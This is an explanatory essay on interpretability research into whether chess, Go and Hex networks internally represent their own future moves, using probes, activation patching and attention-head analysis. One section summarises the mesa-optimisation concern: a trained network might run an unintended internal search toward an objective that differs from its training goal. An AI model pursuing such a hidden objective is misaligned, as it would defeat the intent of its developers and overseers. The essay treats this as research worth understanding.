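# Do game-playing networks represent their own future moves, and does that make them represent themselves?

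## What look-ahead inside a network means, and how it is tested

Look-ahead means choosing a move by working out what would come after it. Human chess players do this, and so do conventional chess programs, whose programmers wrote the procedure into them. A neural network computes its move through a long chain of arithmetic, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the adjustable numbers it uses, called weights. Over the past few years, researchers have examined networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban to find out whether training alone can produce look-ahead inside the network.

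*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a short puzzle as its running example. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. These studies count each action by one player as one move, so the mate is the third move. The whole sequence is the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

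Suppose a network takes in the starting position and outputs the knight move. By itself, the move just loses a knight; it makes sense only because of the rook. The network may have represented the mate before it played the sacrifice, but the move alone doesn't show that it did.

### Networks that play without searching

Most of the chess work concerns AlphaZero, which DeepMind built, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an engine on the same lines. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero's network as one function with two outputs:

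(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for the weights. The policy head is the part of the network that computes **p**, a list giving a probability for every possible move. A network that picks its moves from **p** alone is a policy network. The value head computes v, an estimate of the game's result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

In a real game, AlphaZero chooses its moves using Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move the network rates most probable. This hand-written program tries out hundreds of continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to high values so far, and have not yet been tried much. AlphaZero then selects a move based on how often the search visited each one. This is external search, because ordinary code outside the network does the looking ahead.

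Training needs no human games. The weights start at random, the program plays against itself with the search running, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part pulls the value head's estimate towards z, the actual result of the game. The second part, summed over all moves, pulls the policy head's probabilities towards π, each move's share of the search's visits. The last part keeps the weights small. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in the self-play that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied. If 600 of those 800 began with knight to g6, the policy head's target for that move would be 0.75. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives the same training method for Leela, though, as Jenner and colleagues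 point out, the network it examines learned from games that an earlier Leela model had produced using search.

The policy head's target is therefore a product of look-ahead. The search found the mate by trying the moves, and the policy head has to match the search's result in a single pass, without trying any moves. McGrath and colleagues observe that this indirectly pushes the network to predict the consequences of its moves.

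It also explains why these studies switch external search off. The search program's tree already contains future moves, so only with search off must whatever deals with the future be inside the network. The programs are considerably weaker without search, but they still play well enough that their strength needs explaining. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* in which AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 with the policy network alone. Leela dropped from 2858 to 2292. (A gap of 400 Elo points means that the stronger side should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores.) Leela's value head alone reached 2418, but the policy network is cleaner to study because a program playing from a value head must try every legal move and evaluate the resulting position, which is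 already a one-move search outside the network.

### Patterns, look-ahead and search

There are at least three ways in which a network could come to play knight to g6.

The network might recognise a pattern in how the pieces stand and favour moves that tend to be good in such arrangements, such as the knight fork, an example given by Jenner and colleagues. With enough rules of this kind, it could rate the sacrifice highly because similar sacrifices had worked in training positions like this one, without representing a rook on h4. Plain memorisation is not a plausible explanation, because a network can also do well on positions it has not seen. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million weights on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, of which only 1.33% had starting positions that appeared in training.

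Or the network might look ahead along one line. Something inside it would then represent the rook's arrival on h4, and this representation would raise the probability of the knight move. If the network represents the rook on h4 but the representation doesn't affect its choice of move, it isn't looking ahead in the sense meant here.

Or the network might search internally, generating several lines (the sacrifice and some quiet alternative, say), judging how each turns out, and selecting the best. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search this way but define a plan as only a sequence of future actions, so a network can have a plan without having compared it with any other. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if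 it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. So one has to check how each study defines its terms before comparing the studies' conclusions.

A network could combine patterns and look-ahead, using patterns to pick out a promising line and look-ahead to check it. It could also use different methods in sharp tactical positions and quiet ones. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

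### Why the inner workings matter

Look-ahead inside a network matters beyond chess programming because of an argument about AI safety by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone can't settle the question. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for good weights. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

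"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises two concerns. A network might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and its objective might differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. Its behavior would look the same either way until it was tested in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

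Chess was one of their examples. The best programs of the time relied on hand-written search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network which played well without it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The reasoning concerns where optimisation is cheapest. Suppose training has P units of it to spend over N different situations, and that producing a network which does x units of its own in each situation costs f(x). Each situation then gets

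(P − f(x)) / N + x

Tuning from training must be divided among the N situations, while the network's own search can go entirely into the situation at hand. Suppose each unit of internal search means giving up 50 units of tuning. With 10 situations, each situation loses 5 units of tuning and gains 1 unit of search, so internal search is not worthwhile. With 1,000 situations, each loses only 0.05 units of tuning for the same gain, so internal search is much better.

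Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumption that every situation needs a completely separate policy fits chess poorly. Chess patterns carry over from one position to another, so a large stock of heuristics remains a plausible alternative to look-ahead. Look-ahead along one line also doesn't meet their definition of an optimiser, because it need not involve comparing options against an objective. Finding it in a network would show that training can produce one ingredient of the kind of optimiser they feared.

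### Reading activations with a probe

While a network processes a position it computes a great many intermediate numbers, its activations. AlphaZero has 16,384 of them at the end of each layer. A probe is a small model that researchers train afterwards to predict some chosen fact from these numbers, leaving the network itself as it was. The usual kind is linear, which means that it takes a weighted sum of the activations z and adds a constant:

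score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

McGrath and colleagues explain the method using simple facts, such as whether the side to move still has both its bishops. Suppose a network has only three activations, and a probe has weights 1, 0.5 and 2 and constant −2. A position with activations 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5 scores 0.8 − 0.1 + 3 − 2 = 1.7. For a yes-or-no question, the probe turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which here gives about 85% for "both bishops". Another position, with activations 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, scores −0.7, or about 33%. Training finds weights that give the right answers on many positions, and the test is whether those weights also work on positions not used in training. If they do, the fact is decodable from the activations.

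A probe can test for future moves by predicting, for instance, the square on which the third move will land. In a puzzle with one winning line, however, the position already determines the third move, so in a sense the information is there before the network has done anything. McGrath and colleagues discuss the general point that a network cannot add information to its input but can put that information into a form that a simple model can read. Probes therefore have to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the winning line itself. For the same reason, researchers train the same probe on the raw board, or on a network with random weights, and measure how much worse it does.

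### Why a successful probe does not show use

Even if the probe works and beats those comparisons, the network may not use the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes what one may infer from a good score as "less obvious" than the score itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that information can be left over from earlier processing and never used by later computation. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the fact in question. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) could decode the opponent's moves from Leela but did not find conclusive evidence that they affect its choice.

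A probe can predict a property well and still fail to identify what the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed the language model Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They then replaced the value the probe was reading with the value for someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted birth years best, but the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A less accurate probe, fitted with a penalty on large weights, reduced the error to about 7.1.

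Their explanation is short enough to follow in full. Along each of the main directions in which the activations vary, the probe's weight comes out as

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. Take one direction with variance 10 and covariance 2, and another that hardly moves, with variance 0.01 and covariance 0.02. Without a penalty the weights are 0.2 and 2, so the nearly silent direction dominates the probe, even if the model makes no use of it. Set λ/n to 1 and the weights become about 0.18 and 0.02. The penalty makes a useless direction less likely to take over; it does not guarantee that what remains is what the model uses.

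Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split within a single probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations down into thousands of separate features and compared the 100 that the probe weighted most with the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Only 12 were on both lists. Removing sets of shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Because these figures come from a language model, they don't establish how wide the gap is in a chess network, but they do show that it has to be measured.

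### Patching, ablation and log odds

Researchers test for look-ahead with interventions, which change the network's activations to see how its output changes. The most informative kind in the chess studies is activation patching, which needs two boards. The clean board is the puzzle. The corrupted board is the same position with a small change that spoils the sacrifice, such as an extra pawn or a shifted piece.

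1. Run the network on the corrupted board and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean board, but at one chosen place, say the square h4 in a middle layer, overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the computation go on as usual.
4. Compare the probability of knight to g6 with what it was before.

Leela suits this test well because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If overwriting some activations makes the probability of the network's move collapse, those activations held information about the clean board that the network needed to choose that move. The knight never goes to h4, so a large effect there suggests that the network represents the rook's future move to that square.

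How much patching reveals depends on the corrupted board. Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Removing half the pieces would change nearly every activation, for reasons unrelated to the mate. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for alterations that disrupted Leela's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network.

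The procedure above puts corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the original activations are necessary for the move. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the sacrifice depends on both a signal for the forced capture and a signal for the rook's path. Corrupting either one breaks the move, so the first test finds both, but restoring only one doesn't bring the move back. If either signal is enough without the other, corrupting one leaves the move intact, so the first test finds neither. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A null result from one kind of patch is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

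Ablation is a cruder method. It replaces activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, so it doesn't need a second board. But it removes all the information the component carried, relevant or not, and it can put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, which makes the output wrong for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Ablation works best when it removes very little, such as a single connection that carries information from h4 to g6.

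The chess studies report the size of these effects in log odds. If a move has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that. When Jenner and colleagues patched the square where the third move lands, in the layer they single out, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, whatever the starting probability. A move at 50% has odds of 1, so its odds fall to 0.153 and its probability to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability, so the same drop takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% only to 94%.

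### Two questions about the self

With these tools researchers can find out, within limits, whether a network uses a representation of the rook on h4. What that representation is about is a separate question. The network would itself go on to choose the rook move, so it may be representing its own future action, and in that sense itself. Or it may be representing only the best move on the board, whoever plays it. Is representing one's own future moves a way of representing oneself? A self-model is a representation of a network's own properties or dispositions that the network uses to predict or adjust its behaviour. What would a probing study have to do to show that a network has no self-model?

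## AlphaZero: probing for chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero, which trained without human games, had learned concepts that human players use, such as king safety or a pinned piece. They were not looking for future moves, but some of these concepts concern what could happen next. The results therefore bear on look-ahead, though less directly than they first seem to.

### From chess ideas to probe targets

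In this study, a concept is a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that evaluates a position by scoring features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They wrote another 116 themselves. Many of these are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once or whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

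AlphaZero's network has 20 layers before it divides into its two heads, and the researchers saved copies of it as training ran to a million steps. For every concept, layer and saved copy they fitted a separate linear probe, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the numerical probes on 30,000 others. With thousands of activations in each layer, a probe with a free hand could pick up accidental patterns. So they made the probes sparse by minimising

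average of (prediction − concept)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The second term penalizes the size of each weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The probe must therefore predict the concept from a small fraction of the activations.

For numerical concepts, the score is r², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the data has equal numbers of yes and no positions, and accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8. The scores are plotted by layer and training step, so the plots also show how well probes do on the raw board (layer 0) and on an untrained network (step 0).

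### What the probes recovered

Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other scores, was hardly decodable early in training. Its decodability began to rise after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts began to become much more decodable at around 32,000 steps, about when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the probability that the network assigned to four standard replies to the opening move 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. A second training run produced matching plots.

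The concepts differ in how much of the future they involve:

| Concept | What it records | What it concerns | How well probes recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece count | How many pieces one side has | Present board | Almost perfectly everywhere, even from the raw board |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's comparison of the two sides' mix of pieces | Present board | Best in an early layer, lost by the last |
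| Bishop's pawns | Pawns on squares of their own bishop's colour | Present board | Poorly even at its best |
| Check | Whether the player to move is in check | Present board | Better over the early layers |
| Queen capture | Whether a player can take the enemy queen | One possible move | Well, improving over the early layers |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for attacks on pieces | Several possible moves, weighed together | Fairly poorly, best in an early layer |
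| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could mate in one if given the turn | A possible move and every reply to it | Well, improving through the whole network |

Probe accuracy may drop in the later layers because the network used a concept as an intermediate step and then discarded it, or because it re-encoded the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The result for Stockfish's total score provides little evidence about look-ahead, even though it looks the most impressive. Stockfish's evaluation function scores a position as it stands, and the engine's search calculates variations separately. A network could therefore match the score closely without representing any line of play.

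### How far the threat of mate looks ahead

Of the concepts in the table, the mate threat is the best candidate for look-ahead. Detecting one by calculation requires trying each of the opponent's moves and checking whether any reply saves the king. McGrath and colleagues concluded in 2021 that training had produced at least a single-move look-ahead inside the network. In the 2022 journal version, they say only that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

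The milder wording fits the evidence better. Chess players can't pass, and a player who faces a mate threat will normally stop it, so the mating move is often never played. The probe also gives only a yes or no, not which piece would give mate or where. And a network might get the answer from a pattern, such as a queen and bishop both aimed at a pawn beside the castled king. The steady improvement from layer to layer suggests a computation with several stages, but even working out where a bishop can go takes AlphaZero several layers, because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares.

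The probe's mistakes provide a second piece of evidence. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of these the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They explain that Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the next capture into account. The explanation is plausible, and this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. But the evidence again concerns a single capture that is already available.

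One group of labels comes closer to a real future move. For each of eight squares, McGrath and colleagues recorded whether the next move in the human game was a capture there. This label depends on more than the board, because two players could choose different moves in the same position. But it covers only a human's next move, not the later moves of a line that AlphaZero would play.

Whether the network uses any of these encodings is a separate matter. McGrath and colleagues did relate the concepts to the value head, by predicting its output v from a list of concept scores **c**:

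v ≈ tanh(**w** · **c** + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Material mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The piece values settled close to those in chess textbooks. The weight on threats shows that the network's evaluations vary with them. But the formula uses threat scores that Stockfish computed from the board, not the network's activations, so it can't show that the value head uses what the probe found.

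McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation and that no value of r² establishes that a concept is present. A sparse probe can also miss information. If the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it stands, the probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger. Changing the board to test one concept at a time is also difficult. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

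### Patterns found without labels

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. McGrath and colleagues therefore also broke the activations down without using any chess labels. AlphaZero stores 256 numbers for each square in each layer, none of them negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates these as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, called factors:

activations ≈ weights × factors

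With 36 factors per layer, each square has 36 weights instead of 256 numbers. The researchers then drew each factor's weights on the board and looked for a chess meaning.

Some factors track possible next moves. One pair tracks the diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent, covering only moves of up to three squares in the first layer and longer ones in later layers. A factor in the third layer counts how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square, which would be useful for calculating exchanges. Another factor appears to mark good moves for the player. In one example, its strongest weight is on an undefended enemy queen.

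These maps show what either side could do from the current position. Any policy network needs something like the player's half of the map to choose a move. None of the factors that McGrath and colleagues describe represents one move as coming after another. However, they could not explain most of the factors in later layers, and the probes for their labelled concepts mostly stop improving after about the tenth layer. The later half of the network could therefore be computing something they did not identify.

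### Concepts drawn from the search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans had not named in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it by a vector **v**, a list of weights on the activations of one layer. To find these vectors, they used AlphaZero's external search, which produces a preferred line of moves and worse alternatives.

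They ran the network on the positions along both lines. Call its activations after t moves **z**ₜ⁺ on the better line and **z**ₜ⁻ on the worse one. They then looked for the vector with the smallest total weight that satisfies

**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every t

A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality trivially, so in practice the two sides must differ by a margin. Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move they are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on the better line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 on the worse. After two moves they are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 on the better line and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 on the worse. A vector that puts all its weight on the first activation scores the better line higher both times, so it may represent what makes that line better. If the better line is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Adding worse lines that branch off later narrows the choice of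 vectors.

Many candidates are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then filtered for novelty, keeping a vector only if they could reconstruct it better from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

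They also tested whether concept vectors can affect the network's choice of move. They used vectors for known strategic themes, with 100 test positions per theme, and shifted the activations slightly towards the vector. AlphaZero's policy network then found more of the themes' correct moves, and the more reliable vectors helped most. McGrath and colleagues did not attempt this kind of intervention. The result supports the method, but humans had labelled these themes, so it doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses each of the newly discovered vectors.

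### What four grandmasters learned

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn the new concepts. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then attempted unseen puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports the four grandmasters' scores anonymously. One grandmaster went from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

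The study was small and had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect odd-looking moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They call the result a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles illustrates what such a concept contains. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The detour matters in one later line, where White sacrifices the queen and the sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move that prepares an advance on the other side of the board. The moves in the two puzzles have little in common, but in both, roughly, White improves the placing of the pieces and exploits a weakness.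 The grandmaster who studied this concept got none of four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Although this method uses whole sequences of moves, it doesn't test for look-ahead inside the network. The search program generated the sequences, and the researchers gave the network each later position as a separate input. The activations for the position after five moves therefore describe a board that the network received as input. The method doesn't show whether the network represented that board, or the moves leading to it, when it had only the starting position.

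### Short-term and long-term concepts in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) added a test of behaviour to the probes in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, which studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. A basic concept is the bridge, a pair of one player's pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the pieces can be connected later whatever the opponent does.

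Lovering and colleagues call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game, as when a bridge is the last gap in a chain between the edges. The same bridge in the middle of an unfinished position is long-term. Probes recovered short-term concepts best from the final layers and long-term ones best from the middle layers. The pattern of pieces is the same in both cases and only its connection to the edges differs, so this result doesn't show that the network looks further ahead in its middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from more of the board, or may feed more directly into the choice of move.

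For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built boards on which the agent would lose unless it correctly answered an attack on a connecting pattern. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win, but in 25% of the tests on cells that could no longer affect the result, it still wasted moves on them. The agent began to pass tests with search before its policy network passed them alone, and its behaviour began to improve before the probe results did. They infer that the search found the concepts and that training then copied them into the network.

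Passing such a test shows that the agent can act as the concept requires, but not that it does so because of the encoding the probe found. Lovering and colleagues say they did not check whether failures to recognise a pattern lead to failures to use it. An agent could also pass without look-ahead, since a network could apply the rule "when the opponent enters one cell of a bridge, fill the other" without representing anything beyond the current move.

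### Ladders in Go

Go offers a clearer case because one of its standard tactics, the ladder, can run across the whole board. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, found that board patterns, including ladders, can be decoded from the early layers of two Go networks. Later work used patching on another network to find out what drives its response to a ladder.

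Players of Go place stones on the intersections of a grid, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with a single empty point beside it. The defender extends the group onto that point, which gives it two new empty points, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats, so the stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of room and loses the group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. The decision to start a ladder can therefore depend on a single stone many moves away.

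A player can find out by playing through the whole sequence in their head or, as a shortcut, by looking along the diagonal for a stone.

Leela Zero is an open-source Go network with 40 layers, separate from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Its input contains nothing specifically about ladders. In 2023, researchers gave it 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether there was a breaker. Without one, the policy network's typical probability for continuing the ladder was 39.7%. With one it was 3.4%. (These figures come from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.)

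The researchers then ran the network on the boards without a breaker while patching in activations from the matching boards that had one. Leela Zero's activations come in 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the typical probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel produced 15.7%.

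So the network uses this signal, which probing alone could not have shown. The signal also forms about as early as it can. Information in Leela Zero travels at most two points per layer in each direction. In one example, the breaker was far enough away that its effect needed at least four layers to reach the start of the ladder, and by then channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

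This speed fits the human shortcut, in which information about the breaker simply passes along the diagonal, but successive layers might instead work through successive steps of the chase. The patching results cover ladders running in only one of the four possible directions, and the network handles the others separately. The results show that one channel carries most of the signal for whether the ladder works, but they don't show that the network represents the stones either player would place along the way.

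### A verdict without the moves

A concept such as the mate threat can be written as

threat(s) = 1 if there is some move m that would give mate, and 0 otherwise

where s is the position. Different positions get the same answer even though the mating moves are different, because the word "some" discards m. A represented future move would have to preserve it.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, a concept probe might correctly detect that White has a forced mate. It would give the same result in a position where a queen gives mate on the opposite side of the board. A network could detect a forced mate by recognising a pattern, and even use that information to choose the sacrifice, without representing any of the moves that follow.

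The method can also miss real look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues had no label for the third move of a line, so their probes could have missed a clear representation of the rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues tested for such a representation directly in Leela Chess Zero.

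## Leela Chess Zero: evidence that the network represents its next move but one

Future moves are easier to look for in Leela than in AlphaZero because Leela's activations map more directly onto the board. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or word fragment in a text.

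The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and each square has 768 activations. In every layer, 24 components called attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pairing of a receiving square, called the query, with a sending square, called the key. Each attention weight sets how much information the query receives from the key. Because any two squares can be paired, information can cross the whole board in a single layer, unlike in AlphaZero.

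The policy head then scores each move using the final activations of only two squares:

score(s → t) = **a**ₛ · **b**ₜ

Here s is the source square, which the piece leaves, and t is the target square, where it lands. The network computes the lists **a**ₛ and **b**ₜ from the activations on those squares, so any information that favours knight to g6 must have reached g6 or the knight's starting square by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network similarly keeps information about the rook's later move on the squares of that move. If the network kept it elsewhere, their tests would probably have missed it.

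They made one change to the network, training it further until it no longer relied on the game's history. Leela normally takes in the past eight positions, with the pieces marked as the player's or the opponent's, so activation patching would have required an altered history for every altered board. The retrained network played as well as before.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a known principal variation, here at least three moves long. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

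- Little Demon 2, a small Leela network with 390,000 weights, gave none of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10%.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second ensures the researchers know which line to look for, since a network that fails a puzzle might represent any of many wrong lines. The third makes the reply predictable, so there is only one third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

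The researchers set these thresholds by looking at puzzles, not by tuning them to the experiments. But they decided to filter with a weaker network in response to early results. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that experiments on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often showed small effects, and that the filter immediately made the results cleaner.

The results therefore cover one in 40 puzzles from a collection that was already tactical. Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Experiments on these puzzles can establish that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not how much this contributes to its playing strength.

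A puzzle that Little Demon 2 fails to solve doesn't necessarily require look-ahead, either. The full network has about 280 times as many weights, so it might solve it by storing more patterns in finer detail.

The filter also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% in the original collection. This is often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece there. Nearly all the effects below are stronger in these same-square puzzles, so the averages mostly describe how Leela handles this kind of tactic.

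In every puzzle that passed the filter, the third move is both the best move and the one Leela would choose on reaching that position. So if the network represents the rook on h4, we can't tell from these puzzles whether it is representing the best move or what Leela itself will do.

### Patching the square where the third move lands

Activation patching requires an altered board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated several hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept an alteration only if it cut the winning move's probability in the full network to below 10% while lowering the move's log odds in Little Demon 2 by no more than 0.2. They also rejected alterations that greatly improved the player's position, since these often just made some other move extremely good. From the rest, they picked the one that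 changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

They then patched one square at a time, in one layer at a time. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 dominated in the late ones. The effects of h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two inputs differ at h6 and g6 feeds directly into the score for the knight move to that square, but nothing in the architecture gives h4 a special role in choosing that move.

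The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

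This comparison is demanding because the line of play determines the third move's square in advance, while the square it is compared with is whichever of 61 other squares matters most. If the third move's square mattered only for a general reason, such as being close to the enemy king, other squares should often matter as much.

Jenner told Filan (2024) in *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. The team examined some of these and found explanations, but Jenner accepted that these might not convince others. The researchers also don't know why the network seems to keep the information mainly on target squares rather than source squares.

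The researchers repeated the experiments with the value head, measuring the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move, and got broadly the same results. The two heads share the main body of the network, so this tests their way of measuring the effect more than it provides independent evidence.

### The attention head L12H12

If information on h4 affects the choice of a move to g6, some part of the network must carry it from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads separately. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

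Jenner and colleagues noticed that this head often has a large attention weight with the first move's target square as the query and the third move's target square as the key. In 29.8% of puzzles, it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the example, such a weight would move information from h4 to g6. They call this moving information "backward in time" because it goes from a later move's square to an earlier one's, though the computation still runs forward through the layers.

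To test whether the network depends on this connection, the researchers set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The loss is hard to attribute to general damage, because the removed weight is only one of about 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position. The pattern across layers is also consistent with this connection, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

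However, the drop exceeded 1.5 in only a little over a tenth of the puzzles. In the rest, some other component may carry the information, or the network may work without it.

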